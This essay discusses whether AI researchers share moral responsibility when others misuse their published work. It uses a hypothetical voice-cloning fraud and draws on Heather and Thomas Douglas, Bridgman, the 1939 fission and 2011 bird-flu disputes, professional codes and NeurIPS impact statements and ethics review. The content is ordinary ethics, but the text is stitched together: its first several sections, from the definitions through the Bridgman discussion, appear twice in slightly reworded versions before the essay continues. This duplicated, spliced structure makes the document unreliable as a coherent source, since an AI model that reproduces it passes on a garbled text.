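# Are AI researchers morally responsible for misuse of their published work?

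## When a researcher shares responsibility for misuse by others

The question of who is responsible for misused research arises when one person publishes a discovery or tool and another, usually a stranger, does harm with it. Physicists argued about it after the atomic bombings of 1945. Biologists took it up in the 2000s, when they began to worry that terrorists might learn from journals how to make dangerous viruses. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now face it too, because they publish papers, programs and trained models that are often free for anyone to download. Some people blame only the person who did the harm, while others think that authors share the blame, at least when they could have foreseen the harm.

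In this debate, misuse is the deliberate harmful use of research by someone other than its authors. It excludes accidents and harm that follows when people use the work as its authors intended. Misuse is possible because research can be dual use, meaning that the same work can serve good ends and bad ones. Writers on AI define dual use differently. In *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, van Miltenburg (2025) adopts a broad definition that includes any unintended consequence that hurts people, and notes a narrower one that covers only intentional, harmful reuse. The narrower definition fits the question of misuse.

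### Blame and the duty of care

Suppose a university team publishes a method that copies a person's voice from a ten-second recording. The team built it for patients who are about to lose their speech to illness, and it puts the paper, code and trained model online together. Months later, a fraudster downloads the model, clones a young man's voice from a video, and calls the man's grandmother to ask for bail money, which she pays.

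The team can be responsible in two senses. One is blame for what it has already done, which applies if the team did wrong and the grandmother can fairly hold it to account for part of her loss. The other is a duty of care, before publishing, to think about likely misuse and take reasonable steps against it. A team may be responsible in one sense but not the other. If it met its duty of care, it may deserve no blame even when its work is later used in a fraud. But a team that uploads everything without considering misuse has failed in that duty, even if no criminal ever uses the work.

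Legal liability is also separate from moral responsibility. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, point out that even if a research practice is immoral, it doesn't follow that the law should forbid it. We can learn little about whether the team acted well from whether the grandmother could sue.

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas (2003) connects blame to a failure to take due care, using Joel Feinberg's distinction between recklessness and negligence. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one unknowingly but ought to have known. Douglas gives the example of a person who sets fire to a field in a dry summer to clear the brush. He is to blame for his neighbours' losses whether he never thought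 about how to control the fire, which is negligent, or thought about it and went ahead regardless, which is reckless.

### Five tests for the voice-cloning team

How much blame the team deserves depends on how much its work contributed to the fraud, on what it could foresee, on the fraudster's free choice, on whether someone else would have published the same thing anyway, and on how burdensome precautions would have been.

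Causation is the easiest of these conditions to meet and the least decisive. Heather Douglas treats some causal link as necessary for blame but far from sufficient. The fraudster ran the team's own model, so the link is short. A mathematician whose old theorem is used in the model also contributed to the fraud, but nobody would blame him. An author who published only an idea, which others had to turn into a working tool, falls between these two cases.

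Foreseeability is a more useful test. A harm is foreseeable if a competent researcher could reasonably have expected it at the time of publication. When van Miltenburg asked members of a research group on language generation in October 2024 what harms their technology might do, three of the 23 who answered named scams or phishing, and one respondent said that better synthetic speech might bring spam by telephone. The sample is tiny, but it shows that some ordinary members of the field had thought of something close to the grandmother's case without much prompting.

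Two of the 23 did not see the point of the question. One called it ridiculous and asked what harms one could foresee from matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. The objection has some merit, because nearly anything could be used to do harm and a duty to worry about everything would be empty. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014) offers a better standard: a clear mechanism by which the knowledge could do harm, and evidence that some people want to use it that way. A tool that imitates a particular person to those who trust him meets this standard, whereas a hammer meets it only trivially, if at all.

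The fraudster is an intervening agent, a person whose free choice to misuse the work comes between its author and the harm. His choice may reduce the team's responsibility without removing it, even though he wanted money and the team wanted to help patients. Thomas Douglas supports this with the case of arms manufacturers, who can also say that they intend no misuse and are not directly responsible for any. Most people think this weakens the manufacturers' obligation to consider how buyers will use the weapons, but few think the obligation disappears. We judge firms that sell cleaning chemicals in much the same way when drug makers also want the product.

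Blaming one party also need not reduce the blame on another. The fraudster can bear the whole blame for the theft while the team bears some for making it easy. In a later essay on engineered viruses, Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, Heather Douglas says that those who release a virus would be most to blame, but that the scientists who developed the knowledge may be blameworthy too, especially if the misuse was easy to foresee. She does not say how much blame the scientists would bear, and it is hard to see how anyone could determine that.

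### Would someone else have published it?

The replaceability argument is that a team made no difference by publishing its work, because another laboratory would soon have published the same thing if the team had kept quiet. AI researchers know the argument well, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has applied it to his own career.

Suppose, for illustration, that fraudsters with the method commit 20 frauds a month, and that a rival would have published an equally good method six months after the team did. Over the five years after the team publishes, fraudsters commit 60 × 20 = 1,200 frauds. If the team had not published, the fraudsters would have started six months later and committed 54 × 20 = 1,080 in the same period. Publication therefore added 120 frauds, the number committed in those six months.

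The argument reduces the team's apparent contribution by nine tenths, to 120 victims. If the rival had been one week behind, the figure would be about five, and if the rival had published the same morning, it would be zero. These figures assume that the rival's version would have been just as easy to abuse. If the rival had planned to release only a paper, without a trained model, the team added more than 120 victims.

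Thomas Douglas says he is not an expert on how much one scientist can slow a field, but he raises three doubts about the argument. Scientists have sometimes delayed dangerous work by months or years, which may give regulators or defenders enough time to prepare. Small delays may also add up, because later discoveries build on earlier ones. And a person can have reason not to join a group that collectively does wrong, even when their own contribution makes no difference. People cut their carbon emissions for this reason, knowing that their own cuts will have no noticeable effect on the climate.

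The last of these points is the most fundamental, because it holds even when one team's decision to publish adds no harm. Suppose three teams are each about to publish the same cloning tool in the same week. Each can truthfully say that the other two would have done it anyway. If that excuses each of them, then nobody is to blame for helping the fraudsters, although the three together plainly did. Someone who thinks that only consequences matter will reply that a team that stays silent gives up the credit and protects no one. That is a fair reply about what one team should do by itself, but a much weaker one about whether the three should have talked to each other first.

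### What precaution costs

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the team could have released the paper to everyone but the trained model only to clinics that applied for it, and that this would have cut the frauds from 20 a month to five. Over the six months, the precaution would have prevented 90 frauds and required only some paperwork from the clinics. A team that skipped it would have little excuse. If the only effective precaution had been to abandon the project, leaving thousands of patients without a voice, the team would seem much less to blame for the same 120 frauds.

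The doctrine of double effect is an old philosophical rule for acts with a good purpose and a foreseeable bad side effect. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, sets out its four conditions. The act must not be wrong in itself, the agent must not intend the bad effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must outweigh the bad. The team easily meets the first three conditions, so its defence depends on the fourth, and therefore on whether it weighed the good against the bad.

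### Bridgman's exemption

Some scientists have denied that the weighing is their job. The best known is Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946. According to a campus news report from October 1945, *Prof Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb*, he told an audience that responsibility for the atomic bomb lay with the government and people who had called for it, not with the scientist. In his 1947 essay *Scientists and Social Responsibility*, he argued that understanding nature takes everything a mind has, so a scientist can accept no handicap in the attempt. Making scientists answer for every use of their results would be such a handicap, and he thought society would lose more by it than it gained. In 1948 *Time* magazine printed his remark, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there," which Jalloh (2024) repeats in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence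 of Science*.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, admitted in *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948) that physicists had "known sin". Yet he also held that no scientist can hope to judge what his research will eventually produce for other people, and that taking responsibility for those results had always been ineffective and would remain so.

Heather Douglas argues against Bridgman, starting from the general duty everyone has not to be reckless or negligent. Taking on a role usually adds duties, as becoming a parent does. Occasionally a role removes one. A defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, but only because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering crime. Nobody has the equivalent job in science. To create it, society would have to place overseers inside every project, with the power to change decisions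 at each stage, and that would destroy the freedom Bridgman wanted to protect. Douglas concludes that scientists must either fulfil the general duty themselves or give up their autonomy to people who will fulfil it for them.

She does not think the value of knowledge excuses researchers either. If knowledge mattered more than everything else, we would hand over our children for biochemical testing, and we do not. Her position does not imply that any particular research should stop, and she expects the vast majority of programmes to continue.

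The argument has a gap when applied to misuse. Her main historical examples are the physicist Hans Bethe's check that the first bomb test would not ignite the atmosphere, and the precautions that biologists took over recombinant DNA. These mostly concern accidents in the work itself, where nobody else has to do anything wrong for harm to occur. To extend the argument to strangers who cause harm on purpose, she also needs to show that a foreseeable risk still counts when it depends on someone else's choice. She defends that claim only in the later essay, and rather quickly.

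Jalloh offers the best defence of Bridgman. On this reading, Bridgman claimed that only the values of science count when a scientist investigates nature and judges evidence, but that moral concerns still bind the same person as a citizen. So he never said that scientists should ignore the consequences of their work. He did war research himself, and in 1946 he wrote to Bethe about the danger that a planned nuclear test might make the ocean explode.

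I think the defence protects researchers' judgment of evidence, but it does very little to excuse the voice-cloning team. Moral worries should not influence a researcher's judgment of whether the method works, because that is a question about evidence. But the choice to put a trained model where any fraudster can download it concerns how to act towards other people, and researchers are responsible for that choice as citizens.

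## When a researcher shares responsibility for misuse by others

Responsibility for the misuse of research is a problem in the ethics of science that arises when one person publishes a discovery or tool and another, usually a stranger, uses it to do harm. Physicists argued about it after the atomic bombings of 1945. Biologists took it up in the 2000s, when they began to worry that terrorists might learn from journals how to make dangerous viruses. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now face it too, because they publish papers, programs and trained models that are often free for anyone to download. Some people blame only whoever did the harm, while others think authors share the blame, at least when they could have seen the harm coming.

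In this debate, misuse means the deliberate harmful use of research by someone other than its authors. It excludes accidents and harm that results from using the work as its authors intended. Misuse is possible because research can be dual use, meaning that the same work can serve good and bad ends. Writers on AI define dual use differently. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) adopts a broad definition that includes any unintended consequence that hurts people, and notes a narrower one that covers only intentional, harmful reuse. The narrower definition fits the question of misuse.

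### Blame and the duty of care

In a hypothetical case, a university team publishes a method that copies a person's voice from ten seconds of recording. The team built it for patients about to lose their speech to illness, and it puts the paper, code and trained model online together. Months later, a fraudster downloads the model, clones a young man's voice from a video, and calls the man's grandmother to ask for bail money, which she pays.

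A research team's responsibility for misuse can mean blame or a duty of care. The team is to blame if it did something wrong, so that a fraud victim can fairly hold it accountable for part of her loss. Its duty of care is to consider likely misuse before publishing and take reasonable steps against it. The two judgments can differ. A team that fulfills this duty may deserve no blame even if its work is later used in a fraud. But if it publishes everything without considering misuse, it has failed in its duty, whether or not anyone misuses the work.

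Legal liability is also separate from moral responsibility, so whether the grandmother could sue does not settle whether the team acted well. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, point out that even if a research practice is immoral, that does not mean the law should forbid it.

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas (2003) uses Joel Feinberg's distinction between recklessness and negligence to connect blame to a failure to take care. A person who creates an unreasonable risk is reckless if they know they are creating it, and negligent if they don't know but should. Douglas gives the example of someone who sets fire to a field in a dry summer to clear the brush. He is to blame for his neighbours' losses because he failed to take the care he owed, whether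 he was negligent and never thought about how to control the fire, or was reckless and thought about it but went ahead regardless.

### Five tests for the voice-cloning team

How much blame the team deserves depends on how much its work contributed to the fraud, what the team could foresee, the fraudster's free choice, whether someone else would have published the same thing anyway, and how burdensome precautions would have been.

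Causation is the easiest of these conditions to establish and the least decisive. Heather Douglas treats some causal link as necessary for blame but far from sufficient. The fraudster ran the team's own model, so the link between the team and the fraud is short. A mathematician whose old theorem is used in the model also contributed to the fraud, but nobody would blame him. An author who published only the idea, which others then had to turn into a working tool, falls between the team and the mathematician.

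Foreseeability matters more. A harm is foreseeable if a competent researcher could reasonably have expected it at the time of publication. In October 2024, van Miltenburg asked members of a research group on language generation what harms their technology might do. Three of the 23 who answered named scams or phishing, and one respondent said that better synthetic speech might lead to telephone spam. The sample is tiny, but it shows that ordinary members of the field had thought of something close to the grandmother's case without much prompting.

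Two of the 23 did not see the point of the question. One called it ridiculous and asked what harms one could foresee from matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. The objection has some merit, because nearly everything could be used to do harm, and a duty to worry about everything would be meaningless. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014) describes a case that suggests a better standard, requiring both a clear mechanism by which the knowledge could do harm and evidence that some people want to use it that way. A tool that imitates a particular person to those who trust him meets this standard in a way that a hammer does not.

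The fraudster's choice to misuse the work may not free the team of responsibility for the harm, even though he wanted money and the team wanted to help patients. He is an intervening agent, someone whose free choice comes between the researchers' work and the harm. Thomas Douglas compares such cases to arms manufacturing. Arms manufacturers can also say that they intend no misuse and are not directly responsible for any. Most people think that this may weaken their obligation to consider how buyers will use the weapons, but few think that it always removes that obligation. Much the same is true of firms that sell cleaning chemicals from which other people make illegal drugs.

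The fraudster can bear the whole blame for the theft while the team bears some for making theft easy, because blame is not a fixed quantity that the parties must divide. In *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, a later Upworthy Science essay that discusses engineered viruses, Heather Douglas says that those who release a virus would be most to blame, but that the scientists who developed the knowledge may be blameworthy too, especially if the misuse was easy to foresee. She does not say how much blame the scientists would bear, and it is hard to see how anyone could determine that.

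### Would someone else have published it?

According to the replaceability argument, the team made no difference, because another laboratory would soon have published the same thing if the team had kept quiet. AI researchers know the argument well, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has applied it to his own career.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that fraudsters with the method commit 20 frauds a month, and that a rival would have published an equally good method six months after the team did. Over the five years after the team's publication, fraudsters commit 60 × 20 = 1,200 frauds. If the team had not published, the fraudsters would have started six months later and committed 54 × 20 = 1,080 over the same period. Publication therefore added 120 frauds, or six months' worth.

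The argument cuts the team's apparent contribution by nine tenths, to 120 frauds. If the rival had been only a week behind, the figure would be about five, and if the rival had published the same morning, it would be zero. These figures assume that the rival's version would have been just as easy to abuse. If the rival had planned to release a paper without a trained model, the team added more than 120.

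Thomas Douglas says he is no expert on how far one scientist can slow a field, but he raises three doubts about the argument. Scientists have sometimes delayed dangerous work by months, which may give regulators or defenders enough time to prepare. Small delays may also add up, because later discoveries build on earlier ones. And a person can have reason not to join a group that together does wrong, even if his own contribution makes no difference. Many people would justify cutting their own carbon emissions this way.

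The point about joining a group is the most fundamental, because it holds even when one team's publication adds no harm. If three teams are each about to publish the same cloning tool in the same week, each can truthfully say that the other two would have done it anyway. If that excuses each of them, then nobody is to blame for helping the fraudsters, although the three together plainly did. Someone who thinks only consequences matter will reply that a team that doesn't publish gives up the credit and protects no one. That is a fair reply about what one team should do by itself, but a much weaker one about whether the three should have talked to each other first.

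### What precaution costs

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the team could have released the paper to everyone but the trained model only to clinics that applied for it, and that this would have cut the frauds in those six months from 20 a month to five. The precaution would have prevented 90 frauds and required only some paperwork from the clinics, so a team that skipped it would have little excuse. But if the only effective precaution had been to abandon the project, leaving thousands of patients without a voice, the team would seem much less responsible for the same 120 frauds.

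The doctrine of double effect is an old philosophical rule for judging acts that have a good purpose and a foreseeable bad side effect. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, sets out its four conditions. The act must not be wrong in itself, the agent must not intend the bad effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must outweigh the bad. A team running such experiments easily meets the first three conditions, so its defence depends on whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

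### Bridgman's exemption

Some scientists have denied that it is their job to weigh how their results might be used. The best known is Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946. A campus news report from October 1945, *Prof Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945), says he told an audience that responsibility for the atomic bomb lay with the government and the people who had called for it, not with the scientist. His 1947 essay *Scientists and Social Responsibility* argues that understanding nature takes all of a person's mental ability, so a scientist can accept no handicap in the attempt. Bridgman thought that holding scientists responsible for the uses of their results would be such a handicap, and that society would lose more by it than it gained. "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there," he said in a remark that *Time* magazine printed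 in 1948 and Jalloh (2024) repeats in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), he admitted that physicists had "known sin". But he also held that no scientist can hope to judge what his research will eventually produce for other people, and that taking responsibility for its results had been very ineffective and would remain so.

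Heather Douglas argues against Bridgman. She starts from the general duty everyone has not to be reckless or negligent. Taking on a role usually adds duties, as becoming a parent does, but occasionally it removes one. A defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, but only because the justice system gives the job of uncovering crime to somebody else. In science, she argues, nobody else has the job of guarding against recklessness and negligence. To create that job, society would have to place overseers inside every project, with the power to change decisions at each stage, and that would destroy the freedom Bridgman wanted to protect. So scientists can either carry the general duty themselves or give up their autonomy to people who will carry it for them.

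She does not think the value of knowledge excuses them. If knowledge outweighed everything else, parents would willingly hand over their children for biochemical testing, and they do not. Her position does not imply that any particular research should stop, and she wants the vast majority of programmes to continue.

Her argument has a gap when it is applied to misuse. Her main historical examples are the physicist Hans Bethe's check that the first atomic bomb test would not ignite the atmosphere, and the precautions that biologists took over recombinant DNA. These mostly concern harm the work itself might do if something went wrong, without anyone misusing it. To extend the argument to strangers who cause harm on purpose, she needs the further claim that a foreseeable risk still counts when the harm depends on someone else's choice. She defends that claim in the later essay, but rather briefly.

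Jalloh offers the best defence of Bridgman. On Jalloh's reading, Bridgman never said that scientists should ignore the consequences of their work. He did war research himself, and in 1946 he wrote to Bethe about the danger that a planned nuclear test might make the ocean explode. Jalloh takes his claim to be that only the values of science count when a scientist investigates nature and judges evidence, while moral concerns bind the same person as a citizen.

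This may well justify keeping moral worries out of the judgment of whether a method works, which is a question about evidence. But it does very little to excuse the voice-cloning team. Whether to put a trained model where any fraudster can download it is a decision about how to act towards other people, and the researchers have to answer for it as citizens.

### Who should do the weighing

Miller and Selgelid start from a presumption in favour of research, since knowledge and free inquiry are goods in themselves. They weigh this against the danger, which one can estimate crudely by multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by its badness. Where possible, they would rather avoid the dilemma than weigh the two sides, for instance by publishing a result in a form that only readers with security clearance can replicate. Releasing the voice model only to clinics is another way to avoid it.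 They think that governments share responsibility for the dilemma with the researcher, and that security experts should judge how likely misuse is.

They concede the obvious objection, that nobody has reliable probabilities to multiply. Their account also raises a more awkward one. If security experts are the best judges of misuse, perhaps expert bodies should assess it while scientists get on with science. Thomas Douglas calls this a division of moral labour and considers it the most promising excuse available to scientists. It still fails, for two reasons. First, the excuse holds only if the expert bodies do their part, and mostly they do not. Ethics boards typically ask how a study treats its human subjects and rarely ask what strangers might do with the results, though some AI conferences now do. Second, even a perfect system would do better if scientists made at least a cursory check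 in the rare cases where the risk is clear and severe, which are the cases people argue about.

In *Taking Due Care*, Frida Kuhlau and colleagues (2008) propose that life scientists must prevent a harm when it falls within their professional responsibility, they are able to prevent it, they can reasonably foresee it, it outweighs the benefits, and nobody else could prevent it more easily. They conclude that scientists have no duty to stop bioterrorism, which is beyond their power, but do have a duty to consider how others might misuse their work and to guard access to sensitive material. This seems about right for the voice-cloning team too, since it cannot police the telephone network but can decide who gets the model.

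The last condition is the weakest because each party can use it to shift responsibility to another. The team can say that banks should check large transfers, and the banks can say that telephone companies should trace the calls. But only the team can act before the model is public, and nobody can take the model back once strangers have copied it.

### Fission and bird flu

In two well-known cases, scientists have tried to act on such a duty by withholding results. Early in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard saw that if a splitting uranium atom released enough neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb might follow. He urged colleagues in America and France not to publish their measurements. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway that spring, and the Americans then published too. American physicists did not set up a voluntary system for withholding papers until 1940.

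In late 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave key details out of papers on H5N1 bird flu, because it feared that someone might use them to start a pandemic. The board changed its mind after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. Meanwhile the researchers had agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. Thomas Douglas takes this as evidence against the idea that if one researcher holds back, another will do the work, since any of the scientists could have broken the agreement and none did. That is true, but it shows the power of a small group whose members had all agreed, and one person who abstains in a crowded field has much less.

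As with fission research in 1939, a single AI laboratory that publishes can undo everyone else's restraint. But published AI work can be easier to misuse. A fission paper was useless to anyone without uranium and, in practice, a state's industry, and a virology paper requires a laboratory and trained staff, whereas a fraudster only needs to run the voice model. A paper on how to train a very large AI system is closer to the physics case, because few readers can pay for the computers. Journal editors also had a say in the flu dispute, whereas AI researchers commonly put their own papers and programs online.

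### When the purpose is good

The voice-cloning team meant well, and so did most of the scientists in these disputes. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, show that good intentions do little to settle the question of responsibility. They discuss alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. When researchers work out how to make a model refuse to give bomb-making instructions, a censor can use the same method to make it refuse other topics. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

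Even safety research can serve a harmful end, and researchers can foresee this, but that does not settle whether they share the blame. Ball and Hackemann document the use of a family of techniques, which does not show that any particular paper made censorship easier than it would otherwise have been. They also raise the objection that governments have other means, such as banning foreign models outright. Alignment research has large benefits too, and they do not want it to stop, because unaligned systems would do serious harm. Instead, they ask for independent audits, competition among models, public education and more honest reflection by researchers.

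### What the professional codes ask

Biologists have had a statement on misuse since 2005, when the InterAcademy Panel, a network of national science academies, declared that a good conscience does not justify a scientist in ignoring the possible misuse of their work. Academies in more than 60 countries endorsed this principle, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, which reprints it.

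The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, adopted its current Code of Ethics in 2018. Under the code, members should avoid harm, consider the effects of their decisions on everyone affected, and undo or reduce harm they did not intend. They should also take extraordinary care over risks in machine learning. The code's passage on security covers misuse by others. Members should protect systems against intentional misuse, and where misuse is predictable, the best option may be not to implement the system. This passage is about running systems, so members who only publish a method have to decide for themselves how far it applies.

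The code of the IEEE, the large engineers' association, does not go as far. Its 2020 revision commits members to putting public safety and welfare first, promptly disclosing anything that might endanger people, and helping society understand what new technologies can do. It forbids members from injuring others through their own false or malicious acts, but has no clause on misuse by third parties. An IEEE member who released the voice-cloning model without considering fraud would break the code only if the clause about public welfare were read broadly.

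## Requiring authors to discuss harms: the 2018 proposal, NeurIPS and ethics review

A professional code mostly relies on members to apply it to themselves. Conferences have more leverage over AI researchers, whose careers depend on getting papers into a few large annual meetings. Peer reviewers, who are other researchers, read each submission and recommend whether to accept it. In March 2018, twelve computer scientists led by Brent Hecht of Northwestern University proposed that reviewers use this power to make authors discuss the harm their work might do.

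### The 2018 proposal

Computing papers routinely advertise their benefits to society and leave out the harms. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), a later reissue of the proposal, compares this to a medical literature that reported what treatments cure but never their side effects. It calls on reviewers to insist that every paper and grant proposal discuss all reasonable impacts, good and bad, and support the discussion with references. A paper on generating realistic video, for instance, would have to cover privacy and the damage that fakes could do to democratic debate. Many reviewers could apply the rule to the next paper they review and cite the proposal as their reason.

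Much then depends on which impacts are "reasonable". As a lenient starting point, Hecht and colleagues suggest that authors should address any relevant harm that has had significant media coverage. This test is easy to apply, and it would have required the voice-cloning team to discuss fake audio, which journalists were already reporting on in 2018. But it is a weak test of foreseeability, since the press usually covers a harm only after someone has suffered it. Researchers who build the first tool of its kind may know better than anyone what it could do, but the test would not require them to disclose it. Thomas Douglas's standard would apply to them, because it requires only a clear mechanism for harm and evidence that some people want to use it.

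If the harms seem to outweigh the benefits, authors should describe further research or policies that could tip the balance. If a project still looks harmful overall, the proposal treats grants and papers differently. Reviewers should be very critical of a net-harmful grant application, because taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them. But conferences should still publish a net-harmful paper if its authors are candid about the harms, and reject it if they are not. Universities would later count it against researchers in hiring, tenure and promotion decisions if they kept choosing harmful projects, much as they now count plagiarism.

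This keeps publication open, but it does little for the victims of misuse, since a fraudster can download a voice model just as easily when its paper discusses the harms. The stricter rule for grants may well matter more, because a grant reviewer can influence a project before it starts.

Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can predict how others will use a technology. They reply that researchers already make such predictions when they promise benefits, and that many harmful uses were obvious years in advance. The comedian Kumail Nanjiani had complained on Twitter that the technologists he met had given no thought to the dangers of what they were building. They conclude that if he can see the dangers, computer scientists can too. The point about promised benefits is a good reply to authors who claim they can predict benefits but not harms. However, it does not show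 that anyone's predictions are accurate, and authors could avoid the criticism by not promising benefits.

### The statements of 2020

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, adopted much of the idea in 2020. It told all authors to include a broader-impact statement describing the good and bad effects their work might have on society. Researchers with very theoretical papers could write that this did not apply to them. The rule set off arguments online, including an exchange in which Joseph Redmon told fellow researcher Roger Grosse about having given up computer vision.

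In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the conference proceedings. The average length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the shortest statements read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse in detail. About 10% of papers opted out. The share was 25% in theory and 24% in optimization, but only 2% in applications and 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. Three quarters of the theory papers therefore included some discussion, although their authors were allowed to skip it.

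Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to compare how often the statements mentioned good and bad effects. The average statement contained 4.6 words akin to "positive" and 3.6 akin to "negative", and synonyms for strengths outnumbered those for limitations by about two to one. They call this a crude proxy, since a sentence that promises medical uses may contain none of the listed words. Their word counts also suggest that many authors were not thinking of misuse. "Malicious" occurs 113 times, so at most about 6% of the statements contain it, though some authors will have made the point in other words.

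Some researchers resented the exercise. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 people, of whom 37 had submitted to the conference. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others saw a bureaucratic constraint, or one more burden on overworked people. Most of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than three quarters believed that reviewers ignored it. But opinion was less hostile overall than these comments suggest. 56% disagreed with framing the requirement as broader impact and 44% agreed, and some supporters said the most valuable part was being made to think about the issue. The sample was small and self-selected, because the survey went out through social media and research mailing lists, so these percentages are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

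### The checklist of 2021

The 2021 chairs replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The checklist included a question on whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society, and the chairs gave disinformation and surveillance as examples. Authors could answer no to some questions without risking rejection. They could now put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine.

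Once the statement was optional, most authors left it out. For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found statements in only 32.9% of them. They then read a random sample of 231 statements, 33 of which mentioned malicious users, often implying that the authors could do nothing about them. Only 26 proposed any way of reducing a harm, and only five described one that the authors had put into practice. Some authors argued that their paper shared the known problems of its subfield and added no new ones, which resembles the replaceability argument and has the same weakness.

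Authors who name a possible misuse without countering it may be more blameworthy than if they had not mentioned it. An author who writes that criminals could use a model, and then releases it with no precautions, can no longer claim to have overlooked the danger. Unless the benefits justify the risk, the statement is evidence of recklessness rather than negligence. Authors and their employers therefore have a reason to keep statements vague.

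### Who is competent to judge

NeurIPS gave authors little official guidance in 2020, so researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then in Oxford, published their own guide to writing the statements. Five of its seven authors also helped write *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, an assessment of the requirement. In it, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) argue that AI researchers are well placed to spot likely applications and technical weaknesses, and that early warnings give policymakers more time to respond. But they doubt that most computer scientists can judge how those applications will affect society, because few have any training in it. They also fear that shallow statements could reassure readers that someone has dealt with the risks.

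Their best evidence comes from a British experiment in which a funding agency asked researchers applying for nanoscience grants to list the risks of their projects, including risks to society. Very few applicants discussed environmental effects, and none discussed future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they had felt unqualified for the task. The applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other disciplines. Prunkl and colleagues therefore recommend clearer guidance, outside experts and prizes for good statements. They also want conferences to look for ways to reduce the legal and reputational harm that researchers could suffer for admitting a risk.

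Others put more of the burden on researchers. Inioluwa Raji, then at New York University's AI Now Institute, told Quartz in June 2020 that scientists are obliged to think about applications and to consider restricting research in fields with a high potential for misuse, such as facial recognition.

The two positions disagree less than they seem to, because the duty of care covers only foreseeable misuse. A lack of training in social science is a good excuse for failing to predict how synthetic speech will change elections, but not for failing to notice that a voice-cloning tool could help someone impersonate a relative.

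### How ethics review works

In 2020 NeurIPS also let reviewers flag papers that might pose an ethical problem. Flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told VentureBeat that such papers would need a positive assessment from these reviewers to be accepted (*NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts*). Since 2021 the ethics reviewers have only advised. Their comments go to the authors, the ordinary reviewers and the area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the paper. Only the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

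Few papers have been rejected on ethical grounds. In 2020 ethics reviewers assessed 13 of more than 9,400 submissions. The chairs rejected four for ethical reasons and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as discussing risks more fully or removing a problematic dataset. Liu and colleagues write that a paper could not be rejected for ethics alone that year, which is hard to reconcile with the chairs' account. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, quoted the figures in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, but could not tell what criteria the chairs had used. He accepted that there could be legitimate reasons to reject a paper, such as a breach of professional ethics, but warned that rejecting papers for such reasons could easily lead to rejecting them because people dislike their results or research questions.

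In 2021 NeurIPS expanded the process to 105 ethics reviewers. Ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions to the main track. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the chairs rejected one of these on ethical grounds and accepted eight conditionally, all of which eventually got in. A separate track for datasets rejected one more paper partly for ethical reasons. The chairs meant the process to educate authors, so the low number of rejections is not a failure by their own standard.

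A more serious problem is that reviewers could not agree on which papers to flag. In an experiment, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Specialist ethics reviewers disagreed too. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases and split in another 26%. The chairs also ran a late keyword search and found papers on generating faces or voices that nobody had flagged, and the voice-cloning team's paper could easily have been one of them.

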